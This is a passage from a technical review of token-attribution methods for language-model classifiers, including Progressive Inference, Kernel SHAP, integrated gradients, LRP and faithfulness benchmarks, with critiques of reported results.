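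GAE, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021, combines attention with gradients. It gives more weight to a head's attention where the class logit is sensitive to it. It needs one backward pass to compute the gradients. Kariyappa and colleagues found that GAE marked no sentence in either of their misclassified reviews as evidence against the label, a limitation it shares with raw attention.

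### Gradients

Gradient times input scores each token by multiplying each number in its embedding by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that number, then adding up the products. It takes one backward pass for the whole text. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so the score can be far from the effect of removing the token.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline $b$, such as all zeros, to the real input $x$:

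$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

The scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(b)$ because together they account for the whole change in output along the path. In practice, a program evaluates only a limited number of points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Kariyappa and colleagues used $n$ points, which takes $2n$ passes. This may be too few points for a review with only a handful of sentences, because the number needed depends on how unevenly the output changes along the path, which has little to do with the number of sentences.

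A function with three inputs shows how the methods differ. You and colleagues use $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. They give the leave-one-out and relevance-propagation scores, and the gradient scores are easy to add:

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
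| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Relevance propagation, computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance propagation, computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Leave-one-out and gradient times input agree here only because the product is linear in each input, which is not true of language models. Computing integrated gradients at only three evenly spaced points (the midpoints of three equal segments) would give each input about 7.8, for a total of 23.3. The difference between this total and 24 is a sign that the program checked too few points.

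### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer. At each neuron, it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive 3 and −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small numerical corrections, so the final scores add up to the output score. LRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass.

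Attention complicates layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it multiplies weights by values, and both affect the result. A variant called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. The newer AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values.

You et al. prove that AttnLRP's equal division violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. The last two rows of the table give their proof, in which two networks compute the same product in different orders. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, $x_3$ gets half of the relevance and the other two inputs share the rest. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half.

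How much this matters in practice is less certain. An ordinary attention layer has a softmax between its two multiplications, so a developer cannot simply regroup them, which is why You and colleagues demonstrated the problem in small image classifiers without a softmax. Someone explaining one fixed GPT-2 would get the same scores every time, but those scores might partly reflect how its programmers arranged the arithmetic.

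They also suspect AttnLRP's rule for the softmax. On BERT models trained on SST and IMDB, CP-LRP, which skips that step, agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did. AttnLRP did better on tests that add or delete features in order of their scores. Leave-one-out undervalues redundant words, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a method is accurate. Neither result establishes which variant would work better on a decoder-only classifier.

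Kariyappa and colleagues used CP-LRP in their benchmarks but changed how each token's score is computed. LRP and gradient times input both produce a list of numbers for each token, one per entry of its embedding. Adding the numbers keeps the sign, but Kariyappa and colleagues treated the list as a vector and used its length, because this improved the benchmark results. For the numbers 3 and −4, the sum is −1 and the length is 5. Scores based on length can't be negative, and they no longer add up to the output. For the coloured reviews, the team went back to signed scores.

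### Networks trained to explain

A developer who expects to explain thousands of predictions can train a second network to produce the explanations. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained a small recurrent network to assign each token a mask value between 0 and 1 for each class. They multiplied the token's embedding by this value and passed the result to the original classifier, whose parameters stayed fixed. Training rewarded masks that satisfied four conditions:

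- The classifier predicts the correct class from the masked text.
- It becomes uncertain when the mask is inverted.
- The mask keeps only a limited share of the text.
- Neighbouring tokens get similar values.

They present the method as one for text but tested it only on DNA sequences. Training took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and the network then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each level of biological classification, so it could have produced only about 2,200 explanations in the time the network took to train.

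With the masks applied, the classifier identified the broadest biological group 98.4% of the time, compared with 99.1% on the full sequences and 46.7% with the masks inverted. Accuracy dropped to 76.4% when Berman and colleagues rounded the mask values to 0 or 1. The classifier evidently used a good deal of information from partly masked tokens, so those tokens aren't necessarily irrelevant. The masks can also mislead anyone investigating errors, because the training objective rewards masks that lead to the correct class even when the classifier gets the full sequence wrong. A mask may therefore show evidence for the right answer rather than the cause of the mistake.

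Islam and Surdeanu built the explanation into the classifier instead. Their model, LEG, has a shared bidirectional encoder with two heads, one that labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe and one that labels each word. To get the word labels for training, they asked GPT-4o-mini both why a prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. If GPT-4o-mini labeled the prompt correctly both times, even when the question was misleading, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, they kept "hack" and "steal personal data".

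They compared the largest LEG model with SHAP on three datasets, using the F1 score for unsafe words on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Dataset | LEG | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 79.6 | 45.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 75.8 | 39.9 |
| ToxicChat0124 | 66.0 | 21.5 |

The gap is large but is weak evidence that LEG explains its decisions better. The correct answers were GPT-4o-mini's word labels, and LEG had trained on labels of the same kind. SHAP explained a separate classifier, which may have relied on different words. If that classifier had relied on a harmless word, a faithful explanation would have scored lower for including it.

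In a more relevant test, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG had marked as unsafe with the most confidence. On AEGIS2.0, the F1 score for unsafe prompts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 after one word and to 37.8 after three, so the marked words clearly matter to LEG's decisions. But they don't report the effect of masking SHAP's top words or random ones, so the test doesn't show that LEG's choices are better. Since LEG is a new classifier, it also can't explain a decision that another model has already made.

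### Where SP-PI and MP-PI fit

SP-PI and MP-PI fall between the model-agnostic and white-box methods. Like leave-one-out and Kernel SHAP, they measure how the output changes as the text changes, without using gradients. But they are not model-agnostic in the sense that Kernel SHAP is, because they need intermediate predictions. An interface that returns only a final label or probability doesn't provide these predictions, and a single run of BERT doesn't produce them.

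A user without this access can compute SP-PI's scores by submitting each prefix as a separate text. For a review of ten equally long sentences, the prefixes together contain 5.5 times as many tokens as the review. If the service adds its own prompt or end token, every prefix reaches the classifier in the format it expects. Submitting prefixes separately works with any classifier, including BERT.

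MP-PI has no such workaround. Its advantage is that one pass yields several coalitions, so a user who had to submit most of them separately would be better off running Kernel SHAP with the same budget.

### What a user of a closed model can run

If a closed service returns class probabilities, a user can run leave-one-out, LIME, C-LIME, Kernel SHAP, a ContextCite-style fit or SP-PI on separate prefixes. The user doesn't need the logits, because with two classes the log-odds computed from the probabilities equal the difference between the two logits. Rounding can make the log-odds inaccurate when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The difference between 99% and 98% is 0.7 in log-odds, so a service that reports whole percentages would hide smaller effects in that range.

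For a ten-sentence review, leave-one-out is a sensible start because it takes only 11 runs. Kernel SHAP is worth the extra runs if sentences seem to repeat or reverse one another.

A service that returns only a label gives much less information than one that returns logits. Suppose the label is positive whenever the logit is above zero. Deleting "never" or "dull" from "Never dull, moving" changes the label, but deleting "moving" doesn't, so leave-one-out gives the three words scores of 1, 1 and 0. Shapley values computed from labels are 1/3 for every word. Neither result shows that "moving" has the largest Shapley value when the values are computed from logits.

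If the service samples its label at random, the user can estimate the label's probability by repeating each query and counting the answers. With 20 repetitions, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. Estimating the difference between two versions of a text with a standard error of 5 points takes about 200 repetitions of each.

For models that return free text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score each new answer by its similarity to the original. In one summarization test, the rankings from five such measures correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings from the model's own probabilities. For a classifier that answers with one of two labels, similarity can take only two values, so it shows only whether the label changed.

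*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces each word with words close in meaning and compares many answers sampled before and after the change. This can reveal, for example, that a model's legal advice depends on the name of the person involved. The method takes a lot of computation. Trying three replacements for each of 200 words, with 20 answers per replacement, would take 12,000 runs. The scores are distances, so they don't show the direction of a word's effect.

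Asking the model which parts of the text mattered takes much less computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, and measured how much its summaries changed after the top-ranked parts of the source were deleted. C-LIME's rankings scored 12.7 on one news dataset and 14.1 on another, while the model's own rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5. Self-explanation did fairly well, but a user can't tell from the model's answer alone whether it is right about a particular text.

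A user could also explain an open model instead of the closed one, which would let them use SP-PI and every white-box method. *AttriBoT* uses smaller stand-in models to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out, and finds that smaller stand-ins give scores that are less faithful to the original model. The risk of unfaithful scores is greatest for a misclassified review, because the stand-in may not make the same mistake.

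The table shows how many model runs each method needs beyond the one that produced the prediction, counting a backward pass as one run. "Sum" means the scores add up to the model's output or to its change from a starting value.

| Method | Access needed | Extra runs for $n$ features | Signed scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-PI | Head's output at every position | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| MP-PI | Head's output at every position | Chosen budget, such as $2n$ | Yes | Yes |
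| Kernel SHAP | Final output | Chosen budget, such as $2n$ | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | Final output | $n$ | Yes | No |
| LIME | Final output | Often thousands | Yes | No |
| C-LIME | Final output | $5n$ to $10n$ | Yes | No |
| ContextCite | Final probability | Chosen budget, can be below $n$ | Yes | No |
| ReAGent | Final probability and a second model | Hundreds or more | No | No, add up to 1 |
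| Last-layer attention | Attention weights | 0 | No | No, add up to 1 |
| AT2 | Attention weights | 0 after training | Yes | No |
| GAE | Attention weights and gradients | 1 | No | No |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1 | Yes, unless the method takes lengths | No |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 2 per point, such as $2n$ | Yes | Approximately |
| LRP | All layers | 1 | Yes, unless the method takes lengths | Approximately, if signed |
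| Trained mask network | Embeddings and gradients during training | 0 after training | No | No |
| LEG | Training a new classifier | 0 after training | No, labels words safe or unsafe | No |

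## Experimental comparisons and how far to trust them

Kariyappa and colleagues tested SP-PI and MP-PI against six other attribution methods on seven text classifiers. MP-PI had the best average score on every dataset in both tests, and SP-PI usually did best among the methods that need very little computation. The results are encouraging, but several of the leads are within sampling error, and the tests favor methods that work by masking text.

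### Seven classifiers and 500 texts each

| Dataset | Classes | Model | Accuracy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 94.1% | Sentences |
| SST-2 | 2 | GPT-2, 355 million | 92% | Words |
| AG-News | 4 | Llama-2, 7 billion | 95.0% | Words |
| Twitter-Finance | 3 | Llama-2, 7 billion | 91.1% | Words |
| Twitter-Sentiment | 3 | GPT-2, 124 million | 68.2% | Words |
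| Twitter-Emotion | 4 | GPT-2, 124 million | 80.3% | Words |
| TrueTeacher | 2 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 86.2% | Sentences |

Kariyappa and colleagues drew 500 random texts from each test set and explained the model's output for the true class. For nearly a third of the tweets in Twitter-Sentiment, the model predicted a different class.

SP-PI, last-layer attention, GAE, gradient times input and LRP each need at most about one extra pass. Integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and MP-PI each had a budget of $2n$ passes for a text with $n$ features.

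### From a ranking to an area under a curve

The activation study restores features to a masked text, starting with the highest attribution scores, and tracks the probability of the true class. A higher area under the curve (AUC) is better. The inverse study restores the lowest-scoring features first, so a lower AUC is better.

"Never dull, moving" shows what these numbers measure. With the negative logit fixed at 0, the earlier table of invented logits gives the fully masked review a 50% probability of being positive. The exact Shapley values rank "moving" first, "never" second and "dull" last, which fixes the order in both tests:

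| Order of adding | After one word | After two | After three | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation: moving, never, dull | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Inverse: dull, never, moving | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Best possible inverse: dull, moving, never | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

No order scores better than 0.63 in the activation study. In the inverse study, though, the exact Shapley values score 0.50 when a better score of 0.35 is possible, so a method can beat them on this test.

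Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so scores of 5/3, 7/6 and 1/6 get the same AUC as 100, 2 and 1. Someone reading a coloured review also looks at how strong each colour is, and neither test checks that.

### The main results

The table for the activation study includes a random order as a lower baseline and, for each dataset, the best competing method that needs at most one pass. The averages are simple means over the seven datasets.

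| Dataset | Random | Best cheap rival | SP-PI | Kernel SHAP | MP-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.855 | 0.916 (GAE) | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| SST-2 | 0.756 | 0.863 (GAE) | 0.840 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| AG-News | 0.763 | 0.855 (attention) | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.867 |
| Twitter-Finance | 0.763 | 0.811 (LRP) | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.847 |
| Twitter-Sentiment | 0.583 | 0.687 (GAE) | 0.747 | 0.816 | 0.887 |
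| Twitter-Emotion | 0.624 | 0.792 (GAE) | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.929 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.699 | 0.835 (LRP) | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.921 |
| Average | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.910 |

In the inverse study, lower is better:

| Dataset | Random | Best cheap rival | SP-PI | Kernel SHAP | MP-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.761 (GAE) | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.613 |
| SST-2 | 0.735 | 0.603 (GAE) | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.431 |
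| AG-News | 0.758 | 0.620 (attention) | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.596 |
| Twitter-Finance | 0.761 | 0.737 (GAE) | 0.706 | 0.709 | 0.684 |
| Twitter-Sentiment | 0.595 | 0.513 (GAE) | 0.429 | 0.348 | 0.273 |
| Twitter-Emotion | 0.638 | 0.412 (GAE) | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.214 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.671 | 0.468 (LRP) | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.355 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.588 | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.452 |

MP-PI performs best in all 14 comparisons. Among the methods that need little compute, SP-PI performs best on five of the seven datasets in both studies. It loses to GAE on SST-2 and to last-layer attention on AG-News.

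SP-PI is also nearly level with Kernel SHAP on average, which is surprising for a method that adds no passes. It beats Kernel SHAP in both studies on AG-News and TrueTeacher, partly because Kernel SHAP did badly there. On AG-News, Kernel SHAP's activation score was only 0.015 above that of a random order, so with $2n$ samples its ranking may have been mostly noise. Integrated gradients, with the same amount of compute, did slightly worse than random on that dataset.

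### Two percentages and fourteen leads

Kariyappa and colleagues report an improvement of up to 10.3% for MP-PI in the activation study and a reduction of up to 57.5% in the inverse study. The 10.3% is correct and comes from TrueTeacher, where MP-PI scored 0.921 and the best earlier method scored 0.835.

The 57.5% is a slip. It comes from Twitter-Emotion, where Kernel SHAP scored 0.337 and MP-PI 0.214. Dividing 0.337 by 0.214 gives 1.575, so Kernel SHAP's score is 57.5% higher than MP-PI's. The reduction is

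$$\frac{0.337 - 0.214}{0.337} = 36.5\%$$

which is still a large gain.

They also state that their 95% confidence intervals are narrower than the improvements, which is true for most of the comparisons but not all. On AG-News, MP-PI's activation score is 0.012 higher than last-layer attention's, but MP-PI's interval is ±0.019. In five of the 14 comparisons, MP-PI's interval overlaps that of the best earlier method: both studies on AG-News, both on Twitter-Finance, and the activation study on IMDB.

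Overlap doesn't prove that a lead is due to chance. If every method explained the same 500 texts, as the description suggests, the natural check is to take the difference between two methods' scores on each text and compute an interval for the average difference. This removes the variation that comes from some texts being harder than others for every method, and it might well confirm the smaller leads.

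Classifier size may matter more. In the inverse study, MP-PI beat the best earlier method by 0.075 to 0.123 on the five GPT-2 classifiers, but by only 0.024 and 0.025 on the two Llama-2 classifiers. SP-PI shows a similar pattern. It beat the best low-compute alternative without overlapping intervals in both studies on only three datasets (IMDB, Twitter-Sentiment and Twitter-Emotion), and the classifiers for all three use the smallest GPT-2. In the activation study, it lost on one Llama-2 classifier and led by 0.003 on the other.

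The two large models were each tested on a different task, so this could be an effect of the tasks. But the strongest results come from models like the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, while most classifiers a developer would build today are closer to Llama-2.

### A test made of masked text

MP-PI and Kernel SHAP fit their scores to the model's outputs on texts full of fillers, and the two studies evaluate every method on outputs for the same kind of text, presumably with the same "..." filler throughout. If the fillers themselves push the model towards a class (missingness bias), a method whose scores include this effect will predict the curve better. Gradient methods don't have this advantage, since they start from the intact text or from a path between embeddings.

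Twitter-Sentiment shows how much of the score comes from fragments. The classifier gets 68.2% of tweets right. On a tweet that it gets wrong, the true class must have a probability below 50%, because another class beat it. Even with complete certainty on every correct tweet, the average probability at the end of the curve would be at most about

$$0.682 + 0.318 \times 0.5 = 0.84$$

MP-PI's AUC is 0.887, so on average its half-masked tweets gave the true class a higher probability than the complete tweets did. In one sense this is what a good ranking should produce, because it places the misleading words last. But the result depends on how a classifier reads a few words among rows of dots, which it was not trained to do.

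SP-PI's results are somewhat reassuring, because it needs no fillers and still beat most of the low-compute methods. Shared masking can't explain MP-PI's lead over Kernel SHAP either, because both methods use it.

Part of that lead probably comes from the extra coalitions that MP-PI gets out of each pass. Getting more from each pass is the purpose of the method, and the comparison is fair in terms of compute, but it doesn't show whether Kernel SHAP would catch up with more samples. Kariyappa and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP with $16n$ samples but don't report its AUC, which would be the most useful addition to their tables.

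The inverse study puts four rival methods at a disadvantage, because last-layer attention, GAE and the benchmark's versions of LRP and gradient times input never give negative scores. Suppose a positive review contains one hostile sentence and five neutral ones. A method with signed scores can add the hostile sentence first, as the inverse study requires. An unsigned method that detects the hostile sentence's influence gives it a high score and so adds it after the neutral ones.

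Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP produce signed scores, and MP-PI beat both on every dataset. But its margins over the four unsigned methods are a poor measure of how well each method finds the words that mattered.

### Progressive Inference as a baseline for text generation

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) retested Progressive Inference on language models that generate text, so their results provide little evidence about classifiers. Huang and Chan test classification with newer models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but leave out Progressive Inference.

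HETA scores how much an input token $i$ affects the model's next word:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention and value information flows from the token to the prediction position. $S_i$ measures how sharply the output curves as the token's embedding changes, which a plain gradient does not capture. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the predicted distribution. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

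To compare methods, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 inputs, each consisting of two passages and a question. The first passage comes from a story and is unrelated to the question, and the second contains the answer. In their example, the first passage is about a protagonist returning to her village after a storm, the second includes the fact that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis takes place.

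Their measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is the share of the score on the answer's supporting words minus the share on the story:

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B | Phi-3 14B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |
| ReAGent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| Progressive Inference | 2.65 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 2.73 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
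| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

Progressive Inference came fourth of ten methods on every model, also behind one called SEA-CoT.

These DSA values don't fit the metric's definition. Pramanik and colleagues normalize the scores to sum to 1 over the two passages, so a method that put everything on the supporting words and nothing on the story would get a DSA of 1. Signed scores can give a higher DSA. For example, scores of 3 on the evidence and −2 on the story sum to 1 and give a DSA of 5. But HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA of 5.10 is impossible under the stated formula. Some other scaling must be involved, and without knowing it, we can't tell whether the gap of 0.9 between ReAGent and Progressive Inference is large.

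DSA also rewards agreement with labels from GPT-4o and GPT-5, which marked the words needed to answer the question. Two human experts checked the labels on 200 of the inputs and found 93% precision and 88% recall. But even accurate labels describe what a reader would need, which may not be what the classifier used, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms DSA is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

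### What replaced the classification head

A bigger problem for judging Progressive Inference is that Pramanik and colleagues don't specify which variant they ran or how they adapted it to a model that generates text, which has no classification head. The obvious substitute, the probability of the answer's first word read at each earlier position, would work badly here.

In the sentence "Photosynthesis primarily occurs in the leaves of the plant", a language model should give "leaves" a high probability after "occurs in the" because it fits as the next word. That probability drops sharply after "leaves", so SP-PI would give "the" a large positive score and "leaves" a large negative one, even though "leaves" is the answer. The question comes after both passages, so no prediction made within them could answer it.

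Appending the question to each prefix would fix this, as it does for a classifier that expects a suffix. Progressive Inference's fairly good DSA may be a sign that the method was adapted more carefully than in the obvious way, but its rank could depend as much on the adaptation as on the method itself.

Two further tests have scores that are easier to interpret. In the first, Pramanik and colleagues copied internal value vectors from a text containing the evidence into a similar text without it, then checked whether a method's top five tokens included one from the evidence. Progressive Inference passed 62% of the time, integrated gradients 52%, ReAGent 68% and HETA 86%. In the second, they masked the 60% of tokens with the lowest scores before the model checked a factual claim. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points with Progressive Inference's scores and by 3.7 points with HETA's. Progressive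 Inference again came fourth in both tests.

Two other scores in the paper, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, measure how the output changes when the input keeps or loses its high-scoring tokens. On GPT-J, Progressive Inference had a Soft-NC of 0.99 to 1.35 across three datasets, lower than the 1.38 to 1.87 for integrated gradients. On Llama-3.1 70B, Progressive Inference scored 0.95 to 1.20, while integrated gradients scored only 0.13.

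These tables show signs of errors. Progressive Inference, ReAGent, SEA-CoT and another method, fAML, each have exactly the same six scores on Phi-3 as on Qwen2.5, a model from a different family and about a fifth of the size. Separate runs are very unlikely to agree on all 24 numbers to two decimal places, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. The text also calls ReAGent the next best method after HETA on GPT-J for two datasets, but in the table, two baselines beat it on Soft-NC for one dataset and four beat it for the other. HETA may be a good method, but these results are weak evidence for or against Progressive Inference.

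### Scores that depend on how many words survive

Even without such errors, Soft-NC and Soft-NS can mislead. Huang and Chan explain why. Both measures treat an attribution score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 as the probability of keeping token $i$, and replace the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the model's output distribution, and $\Delta_0$ the change when every embedding is zero. Then

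$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

A high Soft-NS value means the kept tokens were enough to preserve the output. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens tend to disappear, and divides the resulting change by $\Delta_0$, so a high value means the missing tokens mattered. Soft-NS as defined here lies between 0 and 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report 2.60 for HETA and negative values for several baselines. A logarithmic scale relative to random scores could produce such numbers, but they don't mention one.

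Suppose method A gives three words scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and method B gives them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. B's scores are A's squared, so the two rank the words identically. But A keeps 1.5 words on average and B keeps 0.89. A will usually get the better Soft-NS just because it keeps more of the text.

On IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and Chan found that the methods kept between 8 and 80 words on average. Random scores kept 80 words and came second of eight on Soft-NS, at 0.132. Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token's value vectors at a time, kept 8 words and came last, at 0.032.

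Their correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Methods A and B then get identical results, since B only needs half of A's exponent. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. The table shows averages over three classification and two generation datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention, and DeepLIFT is a relative of LRP.

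| Method | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
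| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

On sufficiency, random scores fall to last place, as they should, and no method dominates. Apart from ReAGent, the real methods are within 0.02 of one another on each model. ReAGent was the strongest baseline on most of HETA's measures but is the weakest real method here. It ran with fewer steps to save time, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it.

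Huang and Chan's ranking of the methods is less convincing than their correction. Grad-ELLM leads on Soft-NC, but its lead on Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with much higher scores than the other datasets. Without BoolQ, the Llama averages are 0.568 for Value Zeroing, 0.567 for attention and 0.550 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses on each dataset based on its results on these same measures.

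The problem doesn't affect the activation studies, which add back one feature at a time regardless of how large the scores are. Huang and Chan ran a comparable test, adding words back in order of their scores and recording how often the label differed from the original. On IMDb with Llama, last-layer attention scored 0.085 and random scores got 0.172, where lower is better, and only Value Zeroing beat last-layer attention. In Kariyappa and colleagues' IMDb test, which used sentences as features and a small GPT-2 as the model, last-layer attention barely beat a random order, with 0.873 against 0.855, where higher is better.

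Although both benchmarks use the same collection of reviews, attention appears useless in one and excellent in the other. It was also the best of the competing methods that need little compute on AG-News, where the classifier was a Llama-2. Rankings of attribution methods don't seem to carry over well from one model to another, so SP-PI's lead over attention on small GPT-2 models may not hold for other models.

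### Attributions that favour a position

None of these benchmarks tests whether a method favours features because of their position in the text. To test this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random strings of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance. If a method is unbiased, its top-scoring token should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions.

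Kamp and colleagues measured how far attributions departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. With BERT, plain gradients scored 0.39 to 0.53 across three such datasets, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring words scored 0.19 to 0.26, and LIME scored 0.15 to 0.24. With ModernBERT, a newer model, plain gradients scored 0.66 on the strings of full stops and commas, where they gave much more weight to the start of the text.

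Some of this bias could accurately reflect the model, because a network trained on noise may learn to depend on position in arbitrary ways. But the methods gave different results for the same trained networks, so part of the bias must come from the methods.

Two standard measures of faithfulness failed to detect the gradients' severe bias. One compares the model's output on the full text with its output on the top token alone, and the other compares it with the output on everything except the top token. Both gave results close to zero for all six methods, because a model that has learned nothing barely reacts to any change in its input. An activation study would probably have the same limitation.

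For a more realistic test, Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers to detect statements about causes. They joined three sentences into one text and used all six orders. If one sentence has the strongest causal wording, it should get the top attribution score in every order, so each position should have the top score a third of the time. The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. With BERT, the last sentence still got the top score too often, especially in texts without causal statements. The bias was smaller overall with ModernBERT.

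Both models are bidirectional, so these results don't transfer directly to left-to-right classifiers. The sentence-order test does transfer, and it would suit SP-PI and MP-PI well because SP-PI's scores depend on reading order by construction and MP-PI has less data on late features. Kariyappa and colleagues used each text in only one order, so their averages could hide a strong preference for early or late sentences.

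A developer could shuffle the sentences of a few hundred reviews and count how often each position gets the top score. A left-to-right classifier may react to sentence order, so the counts need a reference, such as Kernel SHAP run with many samples on the same shuffled reviews. If a position gets the top score much more often under SP-PI than under Kernel SHAP, that would suggest the preference comes from SP-PI rather than the classifier.

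### SHAP as the yardstick

Using Kernel SHAP as a reference assumes that its scores are right. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, a study of financial predictions. They prompted four open language models (3 to 9 billion parameters) with rows of financial data, such as a company's ratios of profit to assets, and asked them to estimate the probability of bankruptcy, loan repayment or the expiry of a professional licence.

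AlMarri and colleagues computed SHAP values for 250 rows per task by adding features in four random orders. They preferred this to Kernel SHAP because it needed roughly 440 model calls per row instead of 2,205. They then asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the answer with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values.

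The answers matched for 25% to 50% of features, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. Asking for a short explanation as well raised the range to 29% to 57%. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models have little insight into their own predictions. They suggest that the models' answers are based on the features' names, since a word like "profit" sounds positive however the number affects the prediction.

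That may be right, but the SHAP values could be wrong too. The models predicted poorly, with an average ROC-AUC between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP has little to explain when the output is weak and erratic, and four orders are few for up to 20 features. The question to the model also named the feature without showing any row of data, so the model had to state a general expectation rather than explain particular predictions.

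They also compared the SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a conventional model built from decision trees. The direction of a feature's effect agreed 50% to 75% of the time. This comparison doesn't test the SHAP values either, because two different models can use the same feature in different ways.

A direct test would change a feature, such as a company's debt, and check whether the predicted probability moved as the SHAP value implied. AlMarri and colleagues recommend similar sanity checks, in which the explanation should no longer hold after the labels or features are scrambled, but they don't run them. The activation studies are closer to a direct test because they change the input and measure the output. On AG-News, Kernel SHAP with $2n$ samples did little better than a random order.
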